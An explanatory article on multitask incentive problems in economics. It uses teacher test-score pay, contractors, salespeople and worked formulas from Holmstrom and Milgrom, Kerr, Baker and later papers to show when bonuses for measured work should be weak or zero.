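# Multitask incentive problems when only some contributions can be measured

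## What goes wrong when only part of the work can be measured?

A multitask incentive problem arises when one party relies on another for several kinds of work and can measure only some of them. Paying for the measured work then tends to draw time and attention away from the rest. Teaching is the standard example. When Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, reformers and their critics were arguing over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder and take more interest in how their students did. Critics replied that teachers would drill the tested skills and drop whatever a standardised exam misses, such as encouraging curiosity or improving the way students speak and write. They preferred a fixed wage to a bonus for the narrow part of a student's progress that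 a test can capture.

Both sides could be right about how teachers would respond, since a teacher may work longer hours for a bonus and still leave students worse off in everything except the exam. The critics would have reason to worry even if no teacher cheated, though some do. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a far larger scandal in Atlanta, where investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests in 44 of 56 schools. He adds that the continuing debate over test-based pay is less about cheating than about teaching to the test, which breaks no rule.

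### Principal, agent and measure

Economists analyse such cases as a relationship between a principal, who sets a reward to advance its goals, and an agent, who chooses how to spend effort in response. Examples include a school district and a teacher, a client and a lawyer, and a company's board and its chief executive. Effort means the time or attention the agent spends on a task, but Holmström warns against taking the word too literally, since the theory covers many kinds of choices by the agent that the principal cannot see.

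The principal cannot see effort, so she has to base pay on a performance measure, an observable signal that usually equals effort plus random error. A test score, for example, reflects both good teaching and which questions happened to come up. The incentive strength, written α, is the reward per unit of measured performance. The agent earns a fixed wage if α = 0 and receives the whole gain from any extra effort if α equals the full value of a unit of work.

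Random error matters mainly because most people are risk averse, meaning that they prefer a certain sum to an uncertain one with the same average. Performance pay makes income uncertain, so a risk-averse agent will accept it only if it pays more on average, and the principal therefore bears the cost of the noise.

Pay schemes are judged against the first best, the outcome the principal could reach if she observed and directed every effort without cost. She would then pay a fixed sum for the right amount of work and bear all the risk from random variation herself. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016) describes another way to reach this outcome, in which an agent who is indifferent to risk and has enough money pays the principal a fixed fee, as a franchisee might, and keeps everything he produces. Unobserved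 effort becomes a problem for pay design when the agent dislikes risk or cannot afford the fee.

### The benchmark with one task

Suppose that the agent has a single task. He spends effort t on it at a personal cost C(t), and the effort is worth B(t) to the principal. She observes x = t + ε, where ε is a random error with an average of zero and a variance of σ², and she pays a wage of αx + β, where β is a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume an agent whose dislike of risk does not change with his income, and they measure it by a number r. Such an agent values the job at

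αt + β − C(t) − ½rα²σ².

The first two terms are his average wage, and the last is the sum he would give up to be rid of the uncertainty. He raises his effort until one more unit costs him exactly what it earns him, which means that C′(t) = α. The principal, for her part, receives B(t) − αt − β. When the two values are added together the wage cancels out, and the total is

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ².

The salary β therefore only divides the gains between the two parties, and both of them do best with the α that makes the total largest. A small increase in α raises effort at the rate 1/C″. Each extra unit of effort adds B′ − α to the total, while the higher α also raises the cost of risk at the rate rασ². The best α balances the two effects, so that (B′ − α)/C″ = rασ². Solving for α gives the one-task benchmark:

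α = B′/(1 + rC″σ²).

B′ is the marginal benefit to the principal of one more unit of effort. The agent's risk aversion is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure; the best incentive is weaker when either is larger. C″ is the curvature of the effort cost, or how quickly extra work becomes more burdensome. An agent with a steeply curved cost barely responds to a higher reward, so a strong incentive would expose him to a lot of risk for little extra work.

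Take B′ = 1, C″ = 1 and rσ² = 2. Then α = 1/3, so the agent receives a third of the value of each additional unit he produces. If his cost of effort is t²/2, he supplies a third of the first-best effort. The principal could get first-best effort by setting α = 1, but only at a loss. The work would be worth 1, but the effort would cost the agent ½ and compensating him for risk would cost another 1, leaving a total of −½. The total is 1/6 at α = 1/3, compared with ½ in the first best, which she cannot reach.

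In an earlier paper, published in 1987, Holmstrom and Milgrom had given a reason beyond convenience for using a linear wage. The economist James Mirrlees had shown in 1975 that a principal can sometimes come very close to the first best by threatening a severe penalty for results so poor that a hard-working agent would almost never produce them. Such schemes work only if the agent chooses his effort once and for all. A salesperson with a monthly target watches the running total, and Holmstrom notes that someone who has already met the target, or can no longer reach it, may hold sales back for the following month. Under a constant commission the next sale always earns the same, so the salesperson gains nothing by waiting. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when an agent of the kind described above can adjust his effort continuously, a linear wage is the best the principal can offer.

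Evidence on how well the benchmark describes actual pay is mixed. Workers do respond to incentives. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Edward Lazear's study of an auto glass company where output per worker rose by 44 percent after a switch from fixed pay to piece rates. About half of the rise came from existing workers doing more and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there. Evidence for the trade-off between risk and incentives is weaker. Some studies of chief executives find stronger incentives where measurement is easier, while others find no relationship or the opposite one. This is partly because people who tolerate risk seek out risky work, which can hide the trade-off. Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini found this sorting among tenant farmers in Renaissance Italy, and the trade-off appeared once they accounted for it.

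A larger difficulty for the formula is that so many people work for a fixed wage. α reaches zero only if the noise or the agent's risk aversion grows without limit, or if the work is worthless at the margin. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why employers pay fixed wages even where good measures of output exist and workers would respond strongly to bonuses. They concluded that the single-task assumption was the problem.

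### What several tasks change

Now the teacher has two tasks. Effort on the tested skills is t1, which the principal can measure, and effort on curiosity and writing is t2, which the principal cannot. A bonus for test scores still motivates the teacher to work and exposes her to risk, but it also affects how she divides her time between the two tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat this last effect as a fundamental difference between their theory and one-task models.

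How much the bonus distracts the teacher from essays depends on how effort on one task affects the effort she has left for the other. If exam practice left her just as ready to mark essays, a bonus for test scores would do the essays no harm, and the principal could set it by the one-task formula. But the tasks usually compete. A teacher who has spent the evening preparing practice tests has less time and patience left for essays, and a bigger bonus means more such evenings. Economists call two tasks substitutes in cost when more effort on one makes effort on the other harder for the agent, and complements when it makes it easier. If the tasks were complements, for instance because planning a grammar lesson also did half the planning for a writing lesson, the bonus would help both, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the principal should then make it larger.

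In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best incentive depends on how the tasks interact in the teacher's costs. People often argue for rewarding the basics on the grounds that students who have mastered them learn to reason more easily. That may well be true, but a link on the benefit side has no comparable effect on the best incentive, because it doesn't change what the teacher gives up when she moves an hour from one task to the other.

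A principal who wants more of t2 can therefore either pay for it or make t1 less attractive by paying less for t1. If she can't measure t2, she can only do the second. This is the case for a muted incentive, one weaker than it would be if the measured task were the only one. Under some conditions the best incentive is zero, even when the measure of t1 is perfect. But a teacher with a smaller bonus may do less of the tested work. The dispute over teachers' pay therefore depends on how much the untested skills are worth and how much an hour of drill takes away from teaching them. Someone who thinks that schools are mostly for teaching the basics, or that teachers could do more tested work without neglecting the rest, can accept the whole theory and still favour a sizeable bonus.

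Similar conflicts are common in business. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of poorer quality. If inspectors check the quality, workers may neglect the machines instead. Often the neglected task can be measured, but only badly. Holmström gives the example of a seller who is responsible for both the quantity sold and the firm's reputation. Sales are easy to count. The firm can use customer feedback to measure reputation, but unhappy customers write in more often than happy ones, and some of the most important customers never have time to write. If the two tasks are substitutes, the firm should pay the seller less than the full value of a sale, even though it can count sales exactly.

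### Kerr's folly

The idea is older than the mathematics. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published an essay on systems that reward one behaviour while the people in charge hope for another. Its updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), includes a case much like that of the teachers. Society hopes that professors will not neglect their teaching but rewards them almost entirely for research. Publications are easy to count and impress other universities, whereas good teaching is hard to document. Professors who have to choose between the two put their time into research.

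Another of his cases comes from an insurance company that tried to reward accuracy in paying surgical claims by tracking returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who received too little complained loudly, and those who received too much mostly kept quiet, so new employees soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt. The same company gave a 5 percent raise for outstanding work and 4 percent to nearly everyone else, but it withheld the entire raise from anyone absent or late three times in six months, and it got good attendance.

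Kerr traces such systems to several causes. Managers like simple, quantifiable standards and give too much weight to the parts of a job that are easy to see, which are both problems of measurement. He also blames two things that the economists' model leaves out, hypocrisy, where the rewarder is quietly content with what he gets, and a concern for fairness that overrides efficiency. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, objected to the word "folly" because modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. Rewarding one while hoping for the other may then be sensible.

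Kerr relies mainly on anecdotes. He advises organisations to find out what they currently reward and then reward the behaviour they want. This advice works for the insurance company, which could have audited a sample of its payments. It does not help much with creativity or team-building, which Kerr says may go unrewarded simply because they are hard to observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the principal cannot measure B and ask how much she should then pay for A.

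### Agents made of parts

The same problem may arise within a single agent. A company acts as one agent towards its owners, but it consists of departments, each with its own targets. These targets are proxies, measurable quantities that managers use in place of goals they cannot measure. If every part of an agent is rewarded on a proxy, the parts may together neglect a goal of the whole that has no proxy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model cannot settle whether this happens in its current form, because it gives each agent one set of preferences and one cost of effort, and an agent made of parts may have neither.

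## When is it best to pay nothing for the task that can be measured?

The argument for a weaker incentive so far is that a bonus for one task takes effort away from another. That leaves open how much weaker the bonus should be and whether it should ever be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom answer both questions by replacing the single effort in the one-task benchmark with a list of efforts, one for each activity the agent might spend time on.

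### The model with several tasks

The agent chooses a vector of efforts t = (t1, …, tn), which costs him C(t) and gives the principal a benefit of B(t). Each function depends on the whole vector, so effort on one task can change the cost or benefit of effort on another. C is convex and B is concave, which means roughly that extra effort becomes harder for the agent and less valuable to the principal as he does more.

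The principal does not see t, and she need not see B either. A school district may never learn what a year of good teaching was worth. It could not then sell the whole return to the teacher for a fixed fee, as a franchisor might. What the principal does observe is a vector of signals,

x = μ(t) + ε,

where μ(t) gives the average reading that the efforts produce and ε is a vector of normally distributed errors with an average of zero. A table of numbers written Σ, the covariance matrix, records how noisy each signal is and whether the errors tend to move together. There may be fewer signals than tasks. A task without any signal is equivalent to one whose signal has an infinite variance. The function μ can also respond to things the principal does not want, such as creative accounting, but in this section each signal responds only to its own task.

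The wage is linear in the signals. With two of them it is α1x1 + α2x2 + β, and in general αᵀx + β, where α is now a vector with one incentive strength for each signal. An agent whose dislike of risk does not vary with his income values the job at

αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½r αᵀΣα.

The expression αᵀΣα is the variance of his wage. If the errors in two signals are independent, it equals α1²σ1² + α2²σ2². The last term as a whole is the risk premium. Adding the principal's expected gain, B(t) − αᵀμ(t) − β, again cancels the wage and leaves the joint surplus:

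B(t) − C(t) − ½r αᵀΣα.

The principal chooses α to maximize this, knowing that the agent will then choose the t that is best for him. The argument is the same as with one task, except that α and t have more entries and the agent now decides how to divide his effort among tasks as well as how hard to work.

### Why the wage can be linear

The case for weak incentives assumes that pay is linear. The main defense of this assumption, against the objection that a cleverer contract would avoid the problem, is a proof that a linear wage is best for an agent who can keep adjusting his effort. In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) start from a salesperson who sells one unit or none in each of many short periods. He decides how hard to try after looking at his record so far. The principal pays him at the end and can base the pay on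 every detail of that record.

Two assumptions make all the periods alike. The agent's attitude to risk does not depend on his income, so his past earnings do not change how he feels about the next sale. His effort is also equivalent to a loss of money, so past effort does not change his attitude to risk either. The principal therefore faces the same problem in every period and offers the same base pay and the same bonus for a sale. Total pay is then a fixed sum plus the bonus times the number of sales, regardless of when the sales took place.

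The result also covers agents with several tasks. If N kinds of event can occur, the best wage is a linear function of N running totals, however many periods there are. When the periods become very short, the totals behave like the signals in the model above, which are normally distributed with averages the agent controls. The solution is then the same as in the simple problem where the agent chooses once and the principal must use a linear wage. In their 1991 paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom remark that these two unrealistic assumptions exactly offset each other.

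The principal also needs to know less to set a linear wage than to use James Mirrlees's scheme of rare but severe punishments. His scheme requires very precise knowledge of the agent's preferences, beliefs and technology, and small errors can make it perform badly.

Later work has shown that the result does not depend on all the original assumptions. Edmans and Gabaix obtain similarly simple contracts for cases where the agent sees each period's noise before acting, without assuming exponential utility (the formula behind the constant attitude to risk), normal errors or continuous time. Gabriel Carroll found in 2015 that a linear contract is best for a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by its worst case. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider their model most suitable for pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, as with piece rates and commissions,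 and they admit to stretching it beyond that.

### One measured task beside one unmeasured task

Suppose there are two tasks and a single signal, x = t1 + ε, where ε has variance σ². Nothing measures t2. Subscripts on B and C denote partial derivatives, so C1 is the agent's marginal cost of t1, and C12 is the rate at which that marginal cost rises with t2. C12 is positive if the tasks are substitutes and negative if they are complements.

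The agent earns α for each unit of t1, so he continues with it until C1 = α. He earns nothing for t2, so if he does any, he continues only until C2 = 0, beyond which he would need pay to do more.

Suppose that the principal raises α slightly. The agent does more t1. Each extra unit of t1 adds C12 to the marginal cost of t2, and he has to bring that cost back to zero, which he does by changing t2 by −C12/C22. Once he has made this adjustment, the marginal cost of t1 rises by

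D = C11 − C12²/C22

for every unit of t1 added. Since that marginal cost has to keep pace with α, the agent raises t1 at the rate 1/D.

To the principal, each extra unit of t1 is worth B1, and it costs the agent α at the margin. The accompanying change in t2 is worth −B2·C12/C22. It costs the agent nothing, because the marginal cost of t2 is zero at the point he has chosen. The higher α also raises the risk premium at the rate rσ²α. At the best α the gain and the loss are equal:

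(B1 − B2·C12/C22 − α)/D = rσ²α.

Solving for α gives

α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)).

If the tasks do not interact, C12 is zero and the formula reduces to the one-task benchmark. Otherwise, the numerator is the net benefit of another unit of measured work. The agent gives up C12/C22 units of t2 to supply one more unit of t1, and each unit given up was worth B2 to the principal. If the tasks are complements, C12 is negative, so the agent adds to t2 and the numerator grows.

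The denominator depends on how readily the agent responds to the bonus. D is smaller than C11 for both substitutes and complements, because the agent can adjust the other task to make room for the first or to support it. He therefore responds more strongly to the bonus than he would if the tasks were unrelated, which by itself favours a larger α. For substitutes, the loss of t2 in the numerator pushes α down. If t2 matters enough to the principal, this loss outweighs the effect of the stronger response, and the competing task lowers the best α, as Holmstrom and Milgrom say.

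Holmström and Milgrom present the result as a case of what economists call the theory of the second best: when one price cannot be set correctly, it is usually best to adjust the others too. They cite Greenwald and Stiglitz's suggestion that a government might subsidise home fire extinguishers because people with fire insurance take too few precautions of every kind. Similarly, the principal cannot pay for t2, the unmeasured task, so she can only adjust what she pays for t1.

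### A worked example

Let the agent's cost be

C = ½t1² + ½t2² + k·t1·t2 − t1 − t2,

and let the benefit be B = t1 + t2. The last two terms of C mean that the agent likes the first hours of each task and would do some of both without any bonus. The number k is C12, so it measures how strongly the tasks compete. Take rσ² = 2, as in the one-task example. The formula becomes

α = (1 − k) / (1 + 2(1 − k²)).

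| Relation between the tasks | Value of a unit of t2 | Best α | t1 and t2 without a bonus | t1 and t2 at the best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, k = −0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 and 2 | 2.8 and 2.4 |
| Unrelated, k = 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 and 1 | 1.33 and 1 |
| Substitutes, k = 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.93 and 0.53 |
| Substitutes, k = 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.67 and 0.67 |

When the tasks are unrelated, the best α is one-third, as in the earlier benchmark. When they are complements, the bonus raises effort on both, and the best α is nearly twice as large. When they are substitutes, the bonus raises t1 and lowers t2, and the best α falls to 0.2.

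In the substitutes case, the joint surplus is 2 without a bonus and about 2.07 at the best α, so the principal gains little by paying for performance. If she ignored t2 and used the one-task bonus of 0.33, the surplus would be 2.04. A bonus equal to the full value of the work, α = 1, would stop the agent from doing any t2 and cut the surplus to 1, so overpaying for t1 can be worse than paying no bonus.

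The bottom row gives the best α when each unit of t2 is worth 2 to the principal. Each extra unit of t1 gains her 1 but displaces half a unit of t2, which loses her 1, so the best bonus is zero. In the first best, the agent would do 0.67 units of t1 and 2.67 of t2. With no bonus, he does the first-best amount of t1 but only a quarter of the first-best amount of t2. Because the principal can pay only for t1, she cannot raise t2 without reducing t1.

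Better measurement of t1 would not help her here. The noise σ² appears only in the denominator, so when the numerator is zero, the best α is zero even if the measure is exact. If t2 were worth more, say 3 per unit, the formula would give α = −0.2, a charge on the measured work. A charge would seldom work in practice, because the agent could raise his pay by throwing away some of his output. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if he can freely lower measured performance, the principal should set α to zero instead. In that case, the best α is zero whenever a unit of t2 is worth 2 or more.

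When t2 matters little, having a second task can instead raise the best α. If k = 0.5 and each unit of t2 is worth only 0.2, the best α is 0.36, slightly more than if the agent had no second task. The principal loses little when the agent takes time from t2 to do more of the measured task.

### When any bonus is too much

So far, paying nothing for the measured task has been best only for particular parameter values. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove in their Proposition 1 that a fixed wage is best under much broader conditions. Their example is a contractor who remodels a home. Finishing on time is easy to check, and delays can badly disrupt the owner's life, yet these contracts rarely reward punctuality, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. They suggest this is because commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and monitor its quality. A homeowner also cares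 about courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which are hard to measure.

Let t1 be the time the contractor spends on finishing punctually and t2 the time he spends on everything that nobody can measure. Proposition 1 makes two assumptions about these tasks:

1. They are perfect substitutes, so that his cost depends only on the total time, C(t1 + t2).
2. The unmeasured task is essential. The job is worth nothing if he neglects it completely, so B(t1, 0) = 0 for every t1, and otherwise more of either task makes the job more valuable.

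The contractor is also willing to work some hours unpaid. His cost is lowest at T hours, where C′(T) = 0, and he wants extra pay only for hours beyond T. The claim is that the best linear wage has α = 0, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

Suppose first that the wage is fixed. The contractor works T hours and does not mind how he divides them, so the homeowner can ask for the division that makes B largest. This largest value is positive because both tasks get some time. There is no risk premium, so the joint surplus is this value minus C(T).

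Now suppose α is positive. The contractor gains α for every hour he moves from t2 to t1, and the move takes no extra effort, so he moves all of them. With t2 = 0 the job is worth nothing, and the joint surplus is −C(t1) minus the risk premium. Since C is lowest at T, this is at most −C(T), which is less than the fixed wage produces. This is true even without the risk premium, so the fixed wage is also better for a risk-neutral contractor, whose best α would be the full value of the work if punctuality were his only task.

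If α is negative, the contractor spends all T hours on t2. The homeowner could ask for the same division under a fixed wage and avoid the risk premium. So no α does better than zero.

The conclusion also holds when pay is not linear, as long as the wage depends only on x. The wage could include a target, a cap or a prize. Because t2 does not affect the wage, the contractor chooses t1 and then adds hours of t2 only until the total reaches T. If t1 is less than T, he works T hours in all, and the surplus cannot be higher than with a fixed wage. If t1 is T or more, t2 is zero and the job is worthless.

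Suppose B = √(t1·t2) and the contractor willingly works ten hours. With a fixed wage, the homeowner asks for five hours of each task, and the job is worth √25 = 5. With any bonus for punctuality, even a cent an hour, the contractor spends all ten hours on t1, and the job is worth 0. In the quadratic example the agent gave up t2 gradually, but here he gives it up at once, because moving the last hour away from t2 is no harder for him than moving the first.

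In the quadratic example, the best bonus α gets close to zero as k approaches 1. At k = 0.9, with both tasks worth 1 per unit, the best α is 0.07, and a bonus of 0.11 stops work on t2. Proposition 1 is therefore the extreme case of a pattern in which the best bonus shrinks and a slightly larger one does more damage.

The homeowner could do better if she had some measure of quality, even a poor one. Holmström works through this case in his lecture. If the tasks are perfect substitutes and both are needed, any bonus for quantity requires an equal bonus for quality, because an agent paid more for one task would abandon the other. Both bonuses then expose him to the noise in both measures. If an hour divided in the best way is worth 1, the errors are independent and C″ = 1, the common rate comes out as

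α = 1/(1 + r(σ1² + σ2²)).

Suppose quantity is measured exactly, so that σ1² = 0. If quantity were the only task, the best α would be 1. When quality matters too, the best α falls to 1/3 if rσ2² = 2 and to 1/9 if rσ2² = 8. If quality cannot be measured at all, σ2² is infinite and both rates are zero.

The same reasoning applies to any job that combines individual work with teamwork. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider it dangerous to reward the individual part when nobody can tell who contributed what to the team's results. They add that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing and often come with close monitoring of quality, as one would expect if employers understood the problem. This fits the theory but does not test it, since there could be other explanations. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer one for home remodelling, where owners often change the design along the way and each change would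 void a deadline clause.

### How much work the agent gives freely

The result depends on the assumption that the agent will do some work without a bonus. Single-task models usually assume that he will do none. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this is harmless in that case, because the amount of work he would do anyway does not affect the best contract. With several tasks, that amount matters a great deal.

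Suppose the agent in the worked example with k = 0.5 takes no pleasure in the first hours of work, so that C = ½t1² + ½t2² + ½t1·t2. He then does no t2 without pay for it, whatever the bonus for t1. Rewarding t1 therefore no longer reduces t2, and the best α rises from 0.2 back to a third. In this example, the weaker incentive was worthwhile only because it protected t2 that the agent was willing to supply unpaid.

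Proposition 1 depends on unpaid work in the same way. With a fixed wage, the job is worth 5 if the contractor gives ten hours freely, 1 if he gives two and nothing if he gives none. In the last case a bonus for punctuality would do no better, so a fixed wage is still the best contract, but the homeowner should not hire him on these terms. To make hiring him worthwhile, she would have to change the job itself, who owns what he works on or his freedom to do other things.

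Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that people take some pleasure in working, up to a limit. This seems more reasonable for many teachers and craftsmen than for people who do dull or unpleasant work. People may also supply free hours for other reasons, as when a contractor worries about his reputation with the neighbours or an employee expects to be fired if he sits idle. For the result to hold, these motives must not favour the measured task. A teacher who expects promotion for good test results already has an incentive to work on t1, and the school cannot remove it merely by fixing her salary.

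There is another reason to pay nothing if the agent dislikes even the first hour of work. Suppose he has one task, each unit is worth 1, and his cost is ½t + ½t², so his marginal cost starts at 0.5. He won't begin until the bonus rate α exceeds 0.5. With rσ² = 2, a rate of 0.5 exposes him to risk that costs 0.25, however little he works. The principal could gain at most 0.125 even if she directed his effort herself, so any bonus large enough to get him started loses money. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this as a fixed cost of providing incentives. The agent's other tasks can raise it, because someone already busy with a competing task needs a higher rate before he will start a new one.

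### Whether the agent minds how he divides his time

Proposition 1 makes the strong assumption that, under a fixed wage, the contractor is indifferent between all divisions of his ten hours and does what the homeowner asks. If he instead finds the measured work a little more tedious, so that each hour of it costs him 0.1 more than an hour of anything else, he does no measured work under a fixed wage. Since B = √(t1·t2), the job is again worth nothing. A bonus of exactly 0.1 restores his indifference, so the homeowner can ask for an even split and get a job worth 5, less 0.5 for the tedium and, if rσ² = 2, 0.01 for the risk.

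In this version the right incentive is small but not zero. It makes the agent indifferent between the two tasks, so it is zero only if he finds them equally agreeable. If he preferred the measured work by the same margin, the homeowner would need to charge him 0.1 an hour for it. People usually tire of doing one thing all day, so their choices are less extreme than this. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge the point in a note on employees who look after an asset their firm owns. With a general quadratic cost, an employee's commission would always be lower than an independent contractor's, but not necessarily zero.

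A bonus for one task can also lead the principal to ask for the wrong division of effort. The fixed wage works in Proposition 1 because the homeowner wants the most valuable job done and asks for it. *The Economics of Wild Goose Chases* studies a principal who directs an agent to either a task that a contract can cover or one that it cannot. If the agent receives a share β of the output from the first task, the principal keeps only 1 − β of it, but she keeps all the output from the second. Suppose the first task would produce 10, the second 8, and the agent's share is 0.3. The principal keeps 7 from the first and 8 from the second, so she sends the agent to the less productive task. The paper traces all its results to this distortion. The distortion is a further reason for a weaker bonus, even if the agent does exactly as he is told.

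### When only the agent knows which task is easier

A principal who knew that the measured task was more tedious by 0.1 could set the bonus accordingly, but she rarely knows this. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study the case where only the agent knows. They start from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model with two tasks that are substitutes in the agent's cost, but they let the principal measure both tasks, and she wants a balance between them. The agent is one of two types, and each type finds a different task easier.

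Ederer and colleagues prove that no open, linear scheme gets both types to work on both tasks. Suppose the agent's hours on the two tasks are interchangeable apart from their cost. One type finds task 2 a fifth harder than task 1, and the other finds task 1 a fifth harder than task 2. If the scheme pays 1 for task 1 and 1.2 for task 2, the first type is indifferent, but the second works only on task 2. Under any other pair of rates, at least one type works on only one task. Letting the agent choose from a menu of schemes does not solve the problem either.

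This is worse for the principal than Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where a second measure, even a noisy one, let her pay equal rates and get balanced work. Ederer and colleagues suggest making the scheme unpredictable. The principal announces that a coin toss will decide between two wage formulas, one favouring task 1 and the other task 2, and the agent must work before he knows the result. A risk-averse agent protects himself by doing some of both tasks. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict the questions.

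The uncertainty costs the principal money, because the agent wants compensation for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues show that an open contract is better if the principal already knows the agent's preferences, if the agent is not risk-averse enough to balance his effort, or if the principal does not value balance much. The random scheme can be better in some cases, such as when the agent only slightly prefers one task. It does not help the homeowner, because a coin toss can only choose between things that someone measures, and she has no measure of courtesy or good advice.

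### Contracts that fail when circumstances change

The formula for α comes from setting derivatives equal to zero, which economists call the first-order approach. It identifies the agent's best choice only if his gain from effort has a single peak. The quadratic example meets this condition when k lies between −1 and 1, because extra effort of any kind then becomes steadily harder. In more general settings the method can fail. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* gives the example of an academic, who can shift time from research to teaching, service or leisure, so checking small changes in one direction is not enough. The chance of writing a best-selling book may also rise slowly with effort at first and then quickly, in which case the author chooses between serious effort and hardly any.

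Bond and Gomes (2009) avoid this method in *Multitask principal-agent problems* by working out the shape of the agent's gain directly. They study problems such as that of a manager who oversees several projects, which may be complements or substitutes. The manager's gain rises at an increasing rate when his effort is low and at a decreasing rate when it is high. They find that he concentrates his effort too heavily and takes too little risk, and that the optimal contracts are generally fragile, meaning that a small change in the circumstances a contract was designed for can make his effort collapse.

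This is a serious objection to reading an exact best value of α off a formula. In the worked example, a principal who underestimates the value of t2 by a tenth sets α at 0.2 instead of 0.18, but she loses little because the costs are quadratic. An optimal contract of the kind Bond and Gomes describe may be close to a point where effort collapses, so a principal who is unsure of the agent's costs has reason to keep some distance from that point, even if she earns less when her estimates are right. Their result alone does not show whether the safer contract has a weaker or a stronger bonus, because the bonus may have been sustaining the effort that collapses.

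## What if the measure rewards the wrong mix of work?

The contractor neglects quality under a bonus for punctuality because the two compete for the same hours. An agent can also neglect valuable work when his tasks do not compete for his time and he does not mind risk. This happens when the relative effects of his tasks on the measure differ from their relative effects on the principal's benefit. Economists call this mismatch distortion.

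### An agent who learns something after signing

George Baker analysed distortion in a 1992 model where the principal cannot write her true objective into a contract. A firm may care how much a customer will spend over ten years, but nobody can verify that figure when the bonus is due, so the firm pays for each customer who signs instead. The agent accepts the terms, learns something about his situation, and then decides how hard to work.

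Let V′ be what one more unit of effort adds to the principal's benefit in a given situation, and let P′ be what it adds to the measure. Both vary from one situation to the next. If effort t costs the agent ½t², he works until t = αP′. The joint surplus, averaged over all situations, is then

αE[V′P′] − ½α²E[P′²],

where E stands for the average. It is largest at

α = E[V′P′] / E[P′²] = (E[V′]E[P′] + ρ·sV·sP) / (E[P′]² + sP²).

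Here sV and sP are the standard deviations of V′ and P′, and ρ is the correlation between them. The numerator is large when effort moves the measure most in the situations where effort is most valuable. The denominator grows when P′ varies a lot, because the agent then works very hard when the measure is easy to move and hardly at all when it is not. This is more burdensome for the agent than spreading the same total effort evenly.

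For a measure to reward the right work, effort that raises it must also tend to raise what the firm values. Sales and profits may rise and fall together because both follow the economy, even if an extra hour of selling raises sales without raising profits.

Suppose that half of a salesperson's prospective customers will stay for years and half will cancel within a month, and that she can tell them apart. A unit of effort is worth 2 to the firm with a customer who will stay and nothing with one who will cancel. The first best is for her to spend two units on each lasting customer and none on the others, but the firm can count only signatures. If a unit of effort adds 1 to the count with either kind of customer, the best α is 1. She then spends one unit on each customer, and the surplus is half of the first best. If a unit of effort adds 2 to the count with lasting customers and nothing with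 the others, the best α is again 1 and the outcome is the first best. If it adds 2 with customers who will cancel and nothing with lasting ones, the best α is zero. The average effect of effort on the count is 1 in all three cases, so a firm that knew only the average could not tell whether the measure was perfect or worthless.

### Value and measure as two directions

Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie reached a similar result in 1994 using a list of tasks instead of Baker's list of situations. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker used the same kind of multitask model to describe any measure by two quantities, distortion and risk.

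The agent divides his effort among several tasks, so t is again a vector. The principal's benefit is f·t = f1t1 + f2t2 + …, where f lists the value of a unit of effort on each task. The measure is g·t + ε, where g lists how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the measure. The agent's cost is ½|t|², half the sum of the squared efforts, so effort on one task does not affect the cost of another, and the agent does no work without pay.

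With a wage of αx + β the agent gains αg1 from a unit of effort on task 1, and that unit costs him t1 at the margin, so he chooses t1 = αg1. The same holds for every task, which gives t = αg. The principal can change how much he does by changing α, but g alone fixes the proportions. Putting t = αg into the joint surplus gives

α(f·g) − ½α²|g|² − ½rα²σ²,

and this is largest at

α = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²).

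The surplus is then ½(f·g)²/(|g|² + rσ²). In the first best the agent would choose t = f, for a surplus of ½|f|².

If θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows from the same point, then f·g = |f||g|cos θ. Without noise, the contract yields a surplus of ½|f|²cos²θ, which is a share cos²θ of the first best. That share is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

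| Value of a unit of each task, f | Effect on the measure, g | Best α without noise | Effort at the best α | First-best effort | Share of first-best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1/2 |
| (1, 3) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 1/10 |
| (1, 3) | (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | 4/5 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.3) | (1, 0) | 1/10 |

In the top two rows, the measure picks up only t1, and the agent does no t2. The loss grows from half of the surplus to nine tenths as t2 becomes more valuable, yet the best α stays at 1. A weaker bonus would reduce t1 without increasing t2, because the agent does t2 only if paid for it. The advice is the opposite when tasks compete, because a weaker bonus then protects unpaid work.

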